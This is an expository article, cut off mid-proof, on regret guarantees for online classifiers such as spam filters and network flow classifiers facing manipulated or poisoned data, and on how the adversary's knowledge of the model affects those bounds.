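# Regret guarantees for online classifiers facing malicious data: what the adversary's knowledge changes

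## Online classification, regret and malicious samples

Online classification is the task of sorting items into classes one at a time, as they arrive. In most machine learning, an engineer fits a model to a fixed set of examples and checks it on a second set before using it. An online classifier trains while in use. It predicts the class of each new item, receives the right answer, and adjusts its model before the next item arrives. Spam filters can work this way, as can systems that sort network traffic or look for credit card fraud. The theory of online classification makes no assumption about the source of the items. They may be random draws from a stable population, or they may come from somebody who wants the classifier to fail.

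Online classifiers often face data that someone has chosen to fool them. Spammers, for example, reword their mail until it gets through. The guarantees we can prove for a classifier in this setting depend on how much the sender knows about the current model. They depend just as much on what the classifier is compared with, which is easier to overlook.

### One round, step by step

Time runs in rounds, numbered $t = 1, 2, \dots, T$. In each round:

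1. the learner commits to a model $w_t$;
2. a sample arrives, and the learner sees its features $x_t$, a list of numbers describing it;
3. the learner predicts a label;
4. the learner finds out the true label $y_t$ and uses it to choose $w_{t+1}$.

The commitment comes before the sample, so a sender who can inspect the model has a chance to tailor the sample to it.

The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses spam filtering as one of its worked examples. Each email becomes a vector $x$ with one entry per dictionary word, which is 1 if the word appears and 0 if it doesn't. The filter is a vector $w$ of weights of the same length. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results to get the inner product $\langle w, x\rangle$, then classifies the email as valid if the sign is positive and as spam if it is negative. The designer sets a maximum Euclidean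 norm for $w$ in advance.

Li, Liang and Tizghadam's *Robust Online Learning against Malicious Manipulation and Feedback Delay*, which extends a 2021 conference paper, sorts network flows into four classes by their sensitivity to delay. The features include packet lengths and the gaps between packets. The model is a matrix with one column of weights per class, and it predicts the class with the highest score. The network allocates resources by predicted class, so every sender has a reason to make its flows look urgent. The true label comes from slower methods such as deep packet inspection, so in practice the learner receives it some number of rounds later. The rest of this section sets that feedback delay to zero.

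### Losses a learner can work with

The natural score for a classifier is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. It is awkward to minimise because a small change in the weights usually leaves the loss where it was and occasionally makes it jump, so the learner can't use its slope to decide which way to move. The usual remedy is to minimise a convex loss instead, one whose graph never dips below any of its tangents.

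For labels of $+1$ and $-1$ the hinge loss is $\max(0,\, 1 - y\langle w, x\rangle)$. It reaches zero only when the classifier is right with some room to spare. Li and colleagues use a version for many classes. With $s_k$ for the score of class $k$ and $k^*$ for the true class, it is

$$\sum_{k \neq k^*} \max(0,\; 1 + s_k - s_{k^*}).$$

They also try cross-entropy loss, which turns the scores into probabilities and charges the learner for the improbability of the true class:

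$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{k^*}}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

Suppose the four scores are 2, 1.5, 0 and −1. If the true class is the first, the prediction is correct and the 0-1 loss is 0, but the hinge loss is 0.5 because the first score exceeds the second by only 0.5, short of the required margin of 1. The cross-entropy is about 0.58. If the true class is the second, the 0-1 loss is 1, the hinge loss is 1.5 and the cross-entropy is about 1.08.

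Every mistake adds at least 1 to the total hinge loss, so an upper bound on that total is also an upper bound on the number of mistakes. The converse doesn't hold, because a classifier that labels every sample correctly can still accumulate a large hinge loss on samples it gets right only narrowly.

### Regret

An adversary who sets labels by tossing a coin will make any learner wrong about half the time, so no theorem can promise few mistakes outright. Theorists promise something relative. They add up the learner's losses and subtract the losses that the best single model, chosen with hindsight and never changed, would have had on the same samples:

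$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(w_t) \;-\; \min_{u} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(u).$$

This quantity is the external regret, where $\ell_t(w)$ is the loss of model $w$ on the sample in round $t$. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, traces the idea to statistical decision theory around 1950, and its use over repeated rounds to Hannan's 1957 paper on games.

Regret is sub-linear when it grows more slowly than $T$, so that regret per round tends to zero. Most bounds in this field are proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, so a hundred times as many rounds makes the bound on regret per round ten times smaller. For example, if the constant factor is 1, regret is at most 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and at most 1,000 after 1,000,000 rounds, or 0.001 per round.

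A learner with sub-linear regret can still have a large loss, because regret only compares it with the best fixed filter. If that filter misjudges 30% of the mail, a learner that also misjudges 30% has zero regret. The comparison also keeps the samples fixed. A spammer who faced a different filter would have written a different email, yet the comparison tests the alternative filter on the email written for the learner's filter. Li and colleagues define their benchmark this way, evaluating the hindsight model on the features as they arrived, altered or not. Policy regret and Stackelberg regret instead let the adversary react to the alternative filter.

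### The gradient descent bound

An online classifier that takes the obvious approach of refitting each round to all the data seen so far can do very badly against an adversary. Orabona gives a small example in which the model is a number $w$ between −1 and 1 and the loss is $z_t w$. The adversary sets $z_1 = -0.5$ and then alternates between $+1$ and $-1$. From the second round on, the $w$ that best fits the earlier rounds is the worst choice for the current one, so the learner loses 1 each round. A model fixed at $w = 0$ loses nothing, so the learner's regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

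Projected online gradient descent reacts more cautiously. After each round it computes the gradient $g_t$ of the loss at $w_t$ (the direction of steepest increase), takes a step of size $\eta$ the other way, and if the result falls outside the allowed set of models, moves it to the nearest point inside:

$$w_{t+1} = \Pi(w_t - \eta g_t).$$

The hinge loss has no gradient at its kink, but the slope of any line that touches the graph there from below can be used instead.

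The proof needs two numbers: $D$, the largest distance between two allowed models, and $L$, the largest possible length of a gradient. The allowed set must itself be convex, like a ball. Let $u$ be any fixed model in it. Moving a point to the nearest place inside a convex set never takes it further from $u$, so

$$\|w_{t+1} - u\|^2 \le \|w_t - \eta g_t - u\|^2 = \|w_t - u\|^2 - 2\eta \langle g_t, w_t - u\rangle + \eta^2 \|g_t\|^2 .$$

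A convex loss lies above its tangents, which gives $\ell_t(w_t) - \ell_t(u) \le \langle g_t, w_t - u\rangle$. Put this into the line above and rearrange:

$$\ell_t(w_t) - \ell_t(u) \le \frac{\|w_t - u\|^2 - \|w_{t+1} - u\|^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta L^2}{2}.$$

Now add up all $T$ rounds. The distances cancel in pairs, apart from the first and the last, and what remains is

$$\text{Regret}_T \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta L^2 T}{2}.$$

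The step size $\eta = D/(L\sqrt{T})$ makes the two terms equal, and the bound becomes $DL\sqrt{T}$.

The argument assumes nothing about where the losses come from. It holds for random samples, for a sequence an adversary fixed in advance, and for an adversary who sees $w_t$ before picking the sample, because the proof uses only the gradient at $w_t$, taken after the sample is chosen. The subject therefore starts from a $\sqrt{T}$ bound on external regret against an all-seeing adversary, which holds provided that each loss, with its sample held fixed, is convex in the model and has bounded gradients.

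No other algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Orabona proves that for any deterministic learner, some sequence of linear losses forces a regret of at least $\frac{\sqrt{2}}{4} DL\sqrt{T}$, about a third of the upper bound. The proof chooses the signs of the losses by coin flips. The learner's expected loss is then zero whatever it does, but after $T$ flips one side is ahead by about $\sqrt{T}$, which gives the best model in hindsight a loss below zero.

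The constant in the regret bound matters in practice. For the spam filter with hinge loss, a gradient is either zero or the email's own vector, possibly with its sign flipped. The vector of an email with 400 different words has length $\sqrt{400} = 20$. If the weight vector may have length at most 1, then $D = 2$, and the bound for emails of up to 400 different words is $40\sqrt{T}$. This allows an average excess hinge loss of 0.4 per email after 10,000 emails, which is close to useless, and 0.04 after a million.

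### Random inputs and chosen inputs

Another branch of the theory counts mistakes directly and studies which classes of classifiers a learner can learn at all, and this depends on who picks the samples.

If nature draws the data points at random, the relevant measure of a class of classifiers is its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points 0 or 1, some classifier in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

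A threshold rule flags a flow when its mean packet length, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is at least some threshold $a$. A single flow can get either label, depending on $a$, but two flows cannot get every labelling, because no threshold flags the one with the smaller mean and passes the one with the larger mean. The class of threshold rules therefore has VC dimension 1, which is very low, so a learner facing random flows soon makes few mistakes.

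Now suppose an adversary picks the flows. The only restriction is that some threshold must fit all the labels. The adversary first sends $1/2$. If the learner predicts "flag", the adversary announces that the right answer was "pass", which puts the threshold above $1/2$, and sends $3/4$ next. If the learner predicts "pass", the adversary announces "flag" and sends $1/4$ next. Each round halves the interval where the threshold can lie, but the interval always has a midpoint to send, so the learner is wrong in every round. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) uses this halving to build a tree of unlimited depth.

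The Littlestone dimension is defined using trees in which each node carries a point and its two branches stand for the two possible labels. A class shatters a tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some classifier in the class agrees with all the labels along it. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest shattered tree whose paths all have the same length. A VC-shattered set is a tree of this kind with the same point at every node of a given level, as *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes, so the VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension. For thresholds, the Littlestone dimension is infinite, but this depends on unlimited precision. With only 1,024 possible thresholds, a learner that always predicts the majority label among the thresholds consistent with the labels so far makes at most ten mistakes.

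Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, settled how regret depends on the Littlestone dimension $d$ when no classifier is guaranteed to fit all the labels. Sub-linear regret, counted in mistakes, is possible exactly when $d$ is finite, and the best achievable regret over $T$ rounds is then of order $\sqrt{dT}$. The learner must randomise its predictions, because an adversary that can work out each prediction can make all of them wrong, while one of the two constant rules, "always flag" or "always pass", is right at least half the time.

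Gradient descent's regret bound holds for linear classifiers, which include thresholds, even when the adversary plays the halving game and makes the learner err in every round. The learner's hinge loss is then at least $T$, so the bound implies that every allowed fixed model has a hinge loss of at least $T - DL\sqrt{T}$. Some threshold labels every sample correctly, but the samples lie so close to it that no model with bounded weights can classify them with enough margin to make its hinge loss small. The learner therefore has low regret and a 100% error rate, which is consistent with the theorem because regret here compares hinge losses, not mistakes.

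### Manipulation, injection and poisoning

Malicious senders differ in what they control and in what they are after.

In Li and colleagues' setting, a malicious data generator has a real sample of a real class and alters the features it sends to get a classification it prefers. The true label stays the same, so a bulk download that mimics a video call is still labelled a bulk download. A spammer does the same by dropping words that the filter penalises. Manipulation also has drawbacks, which the generator weighs against the gain. For example, software that rewrites packets at full line speed tends to slow the flow down. A round is malicious if the generator has manipulated its sample and normal otherwise, and Li and colleagues allow any mixture of the two. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies such attacks as evasion and dates the first demonstrations against linear spam filters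 to 2004. Theorists usually assume that the sender optimises, but real senders may not. In a study cited by NIST, attackers facing a commercial phishing detector had mostly just cropped, masked or blurred their images.

In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) start with a stream of clean random draws and let an adversary replace the draw in any round with any point it chooses, which need not be an altered version of a clean sample. The label that follows is still correct, but the learner doesn't find out which rounds were affected. For example, an attacker might send the filter emails that no ordinary correspondent would write, or push synthetic flows through the network. The midpoints of the halving game would also be effective injections.

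A poisoning attack targets the model itself by inserting or modifying training data so that the classifier later fails on other people's samples. NIST describes a 2008 attack in which spam contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. After training on it, the filter treated those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate messages. In 2006, researchers had similarly used fake suspicious flows to mislead a system that generates signatures for network worms. Some attackers also control the labels, while those using "clean-label" attacks control only the samples.

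In an online system these categories overlap, because the filter classifies each email when it arrives and trains on it as soon as its label is known. Goel and colleagues point out that an injected sample therefore attacks both prediction and training. A manipulated email also affects both, since the filter trains on the altered message even if the spammer only wanted it delivered.

The gradient descent bound holds for all of these samples, but it includes the learner's loss on the whole stream, including the attacker's contributions. The 2008 attack harmed only legitimate mail, and a filter that correctly classified most of the large volume of spam could have blocked much of that mail with little effect on its total loss.

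## What an adversary can know, and when secrecy matters

Attackers who control the same samples can still differ in what they know when they send them. One spammer writes a whole campaign in advance, another rewrites each day's mail according to what got through the day before, and a third has a copy of the filter and tests every message on it. Theorists sort adversaries by what they see before they act:

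1. An oblivious adversary fixes every sample and label before the first round. It may know which algorithm the learner runs, but it sees nothing of the game itself.
2. An adaptive adversary sees the earlier rounds, including the learner's predictions, before it chooses the next sample.
3. An adversary with an outdated view also sees the learner's models, but only those at least one round old.
4. An adversary with a current view sees the model that will classify its next sample.
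5. If the learner randomises, the best-informed adversary also sees the result of the random draw.

Knowledge of the data still to come belongs on a separate scale, because it concerns the stream and not the learner.

If the learner updates by a fixed rule, an adversary who knows the rule and has seen every earlier sample and label can compute the current model. The observation lag, the number of rounds by which the adversary's view of the model is out of date, then matters only for attackers who lack part of that information, such as a sender who sees only its own traffic.

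Authors name these adversaries differently. Li and colleagues call a malicious data generator clairvoyant if it sees the model in use in the current round, and non-clairvoyant if its information is at least one round old. A clairvoyant generator in this sense knows nothing about future samples, whereas the "white-box" attacker in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) knows the entire data stream in order, as well as the class of models, the training algorithm, its settings and any defences. If training is deterministic, this attacker can work out every model the learner will use. "Oblivious" also has a second meaning. In *Partial Feedback Online Learning* (2026), it means only that the adversary can't see which labels a randomised learner predicted in earlier rounds.

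### Forced mistakes

If the adversary sees the learner's yes-or-no prediction before choosing the label, it can choose the opposite label every time and force $T$ mistakes in $T$ rounds. Exactly one of the two constant rules, "always flag" and "always pass", is wrong in each round, so the better of them makes at most $T/2$ mistakes. The learner's regret is therefore at least $T/2$, and regret per round never falls below one half.

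An oblivious adversary that knows a deterministic learner's algorithm can do as much damage as one that sees everything the learner does. It can run a copy of the algorithm in advance and label each sample with the opposite of the copy's prediction. This produces a fixed list of samples and labels on which the real learner errs every time.

Malicious senders usually can't set the true label, but they may be able to choose which sample to send. Suppose a sender can give a bulk download and a video call identical features. If it sends the download whenever the network would treat those features as urgent, and the call otherwise, every prediction will be wrong.

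### A hidden coin

A learner can avoid this problem by randomising. Let $M_i$ be the number of mistakes that rule $i$ has made so far. The exponentially weighted forecaster gives each rule the weight $e^{-\eta M_i}$, picks a rule at random with probability proportional to its weight, and uses that rule's prediction. The number $\eta$ controls how quickly a rule's weight falls as it makes mistakes.

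The proof follows the total weight $W_t$ of all $N$ rules. It starts at $N$. If the best rule makes $M^*$ mistakes in all, the final total is at least $e^{-\eta M^*}$. Let $q_t$ be the probability that the learner errs in round $t$. The rules that err in that round hold a share $q_t$ of the total weight, and their weights shrink by a factor of $e^{-\eta}$, so

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\left(1 - q_t + q_t e^{-\eta}\right) \le W_{t-1}\, e^{-\eta q_t + \eta^2/8}.$$

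The inequality is a standard one, Hoeffding's lemma. Multiplying over all rounds and taking logarithms gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t - M^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

Setting $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$ makes the right-hand side equal to $\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$. With two rules and 10,000 rounds, this is about 59, compared with a regret of at least 5,000 for the deterministic learner.

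The learner's probabilities change slowly. In this example $\eta$ is about 0.024, so the learner still flags with probability 0.38 after "always flag" has been wrong 60 times and "always pass" 40 times. An adversary who knows the probabilities but not the draw gains little. Its obvious strategy is to choose the label that the learner is less likely to predict, but each such label adds a mistake to the rule with fewer mistakes, which evens the counts. The labels end up alternating, so each constant rule makes 5,000 mistakes and the learner makes about 5,029 on average.

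The bound of 59 applies to the average over the learner's draws. *Learning with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (Lazaric and Munos, 2012) quotes a standard bound for a single run, which adds $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln(1/\beta)}$ and fails with probability at most $\beta$. For 95% certainty, this adds 122 mistakes, for a total of 181.

The learner only needs to keep its random draw secret. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) sets up an adaptive game in which the learner reveals its probabilities, the adversary then decides how to label the sample, and only after that does the learner draw its prediction. The timing of the draw therefore matters in practice. If an email filter makes a new random draw after each message arrives, an attacker can't know the result in advance, even with a full copy of the software and its weights. But if the filter draws one rule at midnight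 and applies it all day, an attacker who can test messages on it can find out how it will classify them.

### Losses that need no secrecy

A learner with a convex loss can average its options instead of picking one at random. Suppose it can answer with any number $p$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means "flag", and its loss is the distance $|p - y|$ from the true label $y$. Where the randomised forecaster would flag with probability 0.38, this learner answers 0.38. Whichever label follows, its loss equals the forecaster's expected number of mistakes, so the bound of 59 still holds, now with certainty and even against an adversary who sees the answer before choosing the label. The same replacement works for any convex loss, because the loss of an average of several models is never more than the average of their losses (Jensen's inequality).

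How useful this is in practice depends on whether a system can act partially on a prediction. A network could give a doubtful flow 38% of the extra bandwidth, and if the harm is proportional to the bandwidth misallocated, the convex loss measures the actual harm. An email filter has no such option, because it must either deliver a message to the inbox or not.

A linear classifier trained on hinge loss has a regret guarantee for that convex loss, but it still makes yes-or-no predictions. It could therefore have low regret in the halving game and still err in every round. The same can happen to Li and colleagues' classifier, because a clairvoyant generator sees both the model and its prediction.

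### Why earlier rounds often give nothing away

Many bounds for oblivious adversaries also hold for adaptive ones. One example is the bound for the forecaster, whose probabilities in each round depend on the earlier samples and labels but not on its own earlier draws. Whatever list of samples and labels an adaptive adversary produces, an oblivious adversary could have fixed the same list in advance, and the forecaster would have used the same probabilities. The bound on $\sum q_t - M^*$ therefore still applies, since it holds for every list. The actual number of mistakes differs from $\sum q_t$ only through the randomness of the forecaster's draws, which the adversary can't influence because it commits to each label before the draw.

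The argument needs fresh randomness in every round. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) applies it to another algorithm, follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds a random head start to each option's record and picks the leader. The learner can draw the head starts once and keep them, or draw new ones every round. An oblivious adversary causes the same expected regret either way, since the head starts have the same distribution in any given round. But an adaptive adversary can exploit a learner that keeps its head starts. If the options are two constant rules, the adversary can work out the size of the head start from past predictions, then predict every later choice and force a mistake each time.

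Whether secrecy matters also depends on the feedback. A learner sorting flows into four classes might find out only whether its prediction was right. What it learns then depends on what it predicted, so the same list of samples and labels can lead to different probabilities, and the argument no longer holds. Even so, *Partial Feedback Online Learning* proves that when the feedback is a set of labels, and the class of classifiers contains one that fits the data, hiding past predictions makes no difference to which classes of classifiers a randomised learner can learn.

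The argument is also limited to external regret. For policy regret, it matters how many rounds back the adversary's memory reaches.

### Classes that secrecy can't rescue

The learner's hidden coin works for any finite number of rules, but not for thresholds of unlimited precision. With such thresholds, an oblivious adversary can play the halving game nearly as well as an all-seeing one by choosing each label with a coin toss before the game starts. Every learner, randomised or not, is then wrong half the time on average, while some threshold fits every label. Expected regret is therefore $T/2$, even if the adversary doesn't know the algorithm.

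*Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) points out that if the adversary may send any sample, the same requirement of a finite Littlestone dimension $d$ applies whether the adversary is oblivious or adaptive. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz (2009) proved an upper bound on regret of order $\sqrt{dT \log T}$, which Alon and colleagues improved to the optimal $\sqrt{dT}$. The adversary in the improved result is adaptive, but it fixes the label before it sees the prediction, and the learner's coin tosses stay private. At 10,000 rounds, the improvement is a factor of about 3. With 1,024 possible thresholds, the dimension is 10 and $\sqrt{dT}$ is about 316, up to a constant factor, while the forecaster's own bound for 1,024 rules is 186.

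Alon and colleagues reached this result through a sampling problem in which adaptivity does make a provable difference. A sampler keeps a random subset of a stream, and each kind of item should make up roughly the same share of the subset as of the stream. If the stream is fixed in advance, a finite VC dimension ensures that a sample of moderate size is enough. But suppose an adversary chooses the items and sees which ones the sampler keeps. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and sends the midpoint, $1/2$. It then moves to the upper half if the sampler keeps the item and to the lower half if not, and repeats this with each new midpoint. Every kept item therefore lies below every rejected one. If the sampler keeps 1,000 of 10,000 items, some threshold has the whole sample below it but only a tenth of the stream. A network that inspects a random tenth of its flows could face this problem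 if senders can tell which flows it inspected. Alon and colleagues showed that sampling is reliable against such an adversary exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) proves a similar gap for learning a probability distribution from a sample to which an adversary has added points.

### What the learner knows about the inputs

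Thresholds become learnable again if the learner has some information about where the samples will fall. In the extreme case, it knows all 10,000 flows in advance, but not their labels. Two thresholds with no flow between them make identical predictions, so the thresholds form at most 10,001 groups. The learner keeps one threshold from each group and runs the forecaster on those. Its regret bound is then $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times \ln(10{,}001)/2}$, or about 215, no matter who chose the flows. For a class of VC dimension $d$, the number of groups on $T$ samples is at most $(eT/d)^d$, which gives regret of order $\sqrt{dT \log T}$.

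A small random part of this information is almost as good. Livni and Singla (2026), in *Adversarial Online Classification with a Preview*, let an oblivious adversary fix the whole labelled sequence, and then show the learner a random fraction $p$ of it before play begins. The rest arrives in the adversary's order. The best achievable excess loss over the unseen rounds is of order

$$\frac{d}{p} + \sqrt{dT}.$$

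For thresholds, the first term arises because the best threshold lies between two neighbouring previewed samples with about $1/p$ unseen samples between them, so the adversary can play the halving game for only about that many rounds. With 10,000 rounds and a 1% preview, both terms equal 100. A larger preview can't improve the order of the bound, because the second term remains. The learner needs only the features and positions of the previewed samples, not their labels, but the sequence has to exist before play begins. A defender can get such a preview by obtaining part of a spammer's prepared campaign, but not if the spammer writes each message after seeing what happened to the last one.

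Random inputs give the learner a different kind of preview, because past inputs resemble future ones. Lazaric and Munos introduced a setting in 2009 in which the inputs come from one fixed distribution, unknown to the learner, and an adversary chooses the labels. Their example is a company that predicts which customers will buy a product. The mix of ages and incomes is stable, but tastes can change overnight when a competitor launches a new product. Their algorithm divides time into stretches, each twice as long as the last. At the start of each stretch, it groups the classifiers by their predictions on all the inputs so far, keeps one per group, and runs the forecaster on those until the next stretch. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{dT\log T}$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. If an adversary controlled the inputs, it could send the same one throughout the first stretch. The learner would then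 keep only two classifiers for the second stretch, and both might do badly on it.

The explicit constants in the theorem are large. For VC dimension 1 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is above 10,000, which regret can't exceed anyway. At a million rounds, it limits the excess error rate to about 25% with 95% certainty. The method is also slow, since with VC dimension 10 and 10,000 inputs the upper limit on the number of groups is about $10^{34}$.

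Lazaric and Munos state their result for oblivious adversaries, but their proof doesn't seem to need that restriction, because the forecaster's bound also holds for adaptive adversaries and the grouping step compares predictions without using labels. Blanchard and Kpotufe explicitly prove a bound of order $\sqrt{dT}\log T$ against adaptive adversaries, for a learner that knows the input distribution.

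The known bounds for fast algorithms differ between the two kinds of adversary. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2024), in *Oracle-Efficient Hybrid Online Learning with Unknown Distribution*, assume that the learner has a routine for finding the classifier that best fits a given set of labelled data, which is what ordinary training tries to do. Before each prediction, their learner simulates part of the remaining game, using inputs from earlier in the stream with random labels. It then chooses the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss. For yes-or-no labels, two calls to the training routine per prediction are enough.

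Wu and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $T^{3/4}$ against an adaptive adversary, ignoring logarithms, and $\sqrt{dT}$ against an oblivious one. At a million rounds and VC dimension $d = 1$, these are about 31,600 and 1,000, before constants. The bounds differ because the learner reuses old inputs, which never represent the distribution perfectly. An adaptive adversary has seen the same inputs and can choose labels that exploit the imperfections. An oblivious adversary decided how to label every possible input before nature drew any of them, so the errors cancel on average. Both figures are upper bounds, and Wu and colleagues don't show that an adaptive adversary can force a regret of $T^{3/4}$ on every fast learner. With unlimited computing time, the gap disappears apart from logarithmic factors.

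### Adversaries who choose among distributions

Blanchard and Kpotufe study the ground between random inputs and chosen ones. In each round the adversary picks a probability distribution from a permitted family, and nature draws the sample from it. A family with one member gives random inputs. A family that contains every distribution lets the adversary send any point it likes. (The injected samples of Goel and colleagues are a different halfway case.)

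The best-known restriction is smoothing, which forbids the adversary to make any region more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as it is under a fixed reference distribution. If the reference is uniform between 0 and 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.01, the adversary can concentrate its samples on any stretch of length 0.01 but no shorter one. It can then play the halving game unhindered for about seven rounds. After that, the interval in play is shorter than 0.01, and samples land in it less and less often as it shrinks. A sender whose packet timings pick up random jitter on the way is restricted in roughly this way, since it can aim at a region but not at an exact point. For any class of finite VC dimension $d$, regret against an adaptive smoothed adversary is at most of order $\sqrt{dT \log T \log(T/\sigma)}$. If some classifier in the class fits all the labels, regret is at most of order $d\log(T/\sigma)$.

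Blanchard and Kpotufe measure regret differently for the two kinds of adversary. For oblivious adversaries, they compare the learner with the classifier that has the lowest expected loss, chosen before the samples are drawn, while for adaptive ones they use the best classifier in hindsight, which is a harder standard. If the labels are 10,000 fair coin tosses, each constant rule makes 5,000 mistakes on average, and so does the learner, so regret on the first measure is zero. The better constant rule in hindsight makes about 40 fewer mistakes on average, so regret on the second measure is about 40.

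Some families of rules are learnable against oblivious adversaries but not against adaptive ones. Blanchard and Kpotufe prove that this can happen even when the VC dimension is 1. Their conditions cover a case where samples are strings of tokens. Each rule has its own string and flags a sample if the sample is a prefix of that string. In each round the adversary picks any string, and nature adds one random token from a practically unlimited supply.

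An oblivious adversary must choose all its strings in advance, so it can't build on tokens nature draws later. Almost certainly, no rule flags more than one of the resulting samples, so a learner that always predicts "pass" does about as well as the best rule. An adaptive adversary labels each sample by a coin toss. If the label is "flag", it extends that sample in the next round, and if the label is "pass", it goes back to the string it extended before. At the end, one rule fits every label, while the learner has been wrong half the time. The adversary used only the tokens nature drew, not the learner's predictions, so keeping the model secret would have made no difference.

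Linear classifiers, which include the spam filter and the flow classifier of Li and colleagues, don't have this gap. Blanchard and Kpotufe prove that, for these classifiers, a family of distributions is learnable against adaptive adversaries exactly when it is learnable against oblivious ones. The condition is that there is a reference distribution with the following property: if a band between two parallel boundaries has little probability under the reference, it also has little probability under every distribution in the family. A single algorithm achieves sub-linear regret for every such family, without taking the family as input. A sender that can set its features exactly doesn't meet the condition, because it can put all its probability into an arbitrarily narrow band. For senders that meet it, regret per round tends to zero against both kinds of adversary, though possibly more slowly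 against an adaptive one.

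## Attackers who see an out-of-date model

A sender who wants a copy of a classifier usually has to build one, for instance by recording how the classifier labelled past traffic and training a second model to give the same labels. This takes time, and an online classifier keeps changing, so the copy tends to be out of date. Li, Liang and Tizghadam modelled this kind of sender in *Robust Online Learning against Malicious Manipulation with Application to Network Flow Classification* (2021) and gave an algorithm with sub-linear external regret against it.

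### The sender's problem

The learner's model is a matrix $A$ with one column of weights per class. For a sample with features $x$, the class scores are $A^\top x$. The allowed matrices form a convex set, and each has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of at most $Z$. The learner's objective on a sample is the hinge or cross-entropy loss plus a penalty $\gamma_c \|A\|^2$, which discourages large weights.

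A malicious data generator has preferences about the scores, which a vector $b$ describes with one number per class. A higher number means that the generator is keener to lower that class's score. In the network experiments, class 1 is the most sensitive to delay and $b = (1, 2, 4, 8)$, so lowering the score of class 4 is worth eight times as much as lowering the score of class 1. Changing the features has a price, which is $\gamma_g$ times the squared distance between the altered features $\hat x$ and the real ones. In round $t$ the latest model the generator can see is $A_{t-\xi}$, where $\xi$ is the observation lag, so it chooses $\hat x$ to minimise

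$$b^\top A_{t-\xi}^\top \hat x + \gamma_g \|\hat x - x_t\|^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best response:

$$\hat x_t = x_t - \frac{1}{2\gamma_g} A_{t-\xi}\, b .$$

For example, suppose there are two features and two classes, and each class's score is the corresponding feature. Let $b = (1, 2)$ and $\gamma_g = 0.8$. A flow of class 2 has features $(1, 1.5)$, which the learner would classify correctly. The generator subtracts 0.625 from the first feature and 1.25 from the second, leaving $(0.375, 0.25)$, so the learner predicts class 1. The generator benefits because the weighted sum of scores falls by about 3.1, while the penalty for the manipulation is about 1.6.

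Suppose the learner has halved the weight behind class 1's score since the generator last saw the model. The altered flow then scores about 0.19 for class 1 and 0.25 for class 2, so the learner still predicts class 2 and the generator gains nothing from a manipulation that would have worked on the older model.

The shift in the formula doesn't depend on $x_t$, so all malicious flows generated against the same model move by the same amount in the same direction, including those the learner would have put in the preferred class anyway. This happens because the generator's objective is linear in the scores and doesn't depend on which class wins.

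In a normal round, $\hat x_t = x_t$. The learner's feedback delay $\tau$ is independent of the observation lag $\xi$.

### ROLC-NC, line by line

Li and colleagues call their algorithm for this setting ROLC-NC, for "robust online classification with non-clairvoyant malicious data generators". It has six lines:

1. Pick a matrix $A_0$ at random from the allowed set and use it in rounds 1 to $\tau + 1$.
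2. From round $\tau + 1$ onwards, carry out the remaining lines in every round $t$.
3. Commit to $A_t$, observe the features $\hat x_t$ and predict a class.
4. Receive the label $y_{t-\tau}$ of the sample that arrived $\tau$ rounds ago, which reveals the cost of that round's model.
5. Compute the gradient $g_{t-\tau}$ of that cost at $A_{t-\tau}$, the model in use at the time.
6. Take a step of size $\eta$ against this gradient, starting from the current model, and project the result onto the allowed set: $A_{t+1} = \Pi(A_t - \eta g_{t-\tau})$.

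This is projected gradient descent with late gradients. If $\tau = 10$, the model for round 25 uses the gradients from rounds 1 to 14, while ordinary gradient descent would also use those from rounds 15 to 24. The learner has to store the features and models of the last $\tau$ rounds to compute each gradient when the label arrives. It doesn't need to know $b$, $\gamma_g$ or $\xi$, or which samples were malicious.

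### The regret bound

The theorem assumes that, with the features held at $\hat x_t$, the cost in each round is convex in $A$ and $Q$-Lipschitz, which means that moving the model by a distance $\delta$ changes the cost by at most $Q\delta$. No gradient is then longer than $Q$. With step size $\eta = Z / \big(Q\sqrt{(1/4 + \tau)T}\big)$, ROLC-NC satisfies

$$\text{Regret}_T \le 2QZ\sqrt{1 + 4\tau}\,\sqrt{T}.$$

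Any two allowed models are at most $2Z$ apart, so at $\tau = 0$ the bound equals the ordinary gradient descent bound $DL\sqrt T$, with $D = 2Z$ and $L = Q$.

The proof also starts in the same way. Let $A^*$ be the best fixed model in hindsight. By convexity, regret is at most the sum of $\langle g_t, A_t - A^*\rangle$ over all rounds. Projection never moves a point further from $A^*$, so

$$\|A_{t+1} - A^*\|^2 \le \|A_t - A^*\|^2 - 2\eta\langle g_{t-\tau}, A_t - A^*\rangle + \eta^2 Q^2 .$$

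Here the gradient comes from round $t - \tau$ and the model from round $t$, but the regret sum needs both from the same round. Replacing $A_t$ by $A_{t-\tau}$ in the inner product leaves a correction:

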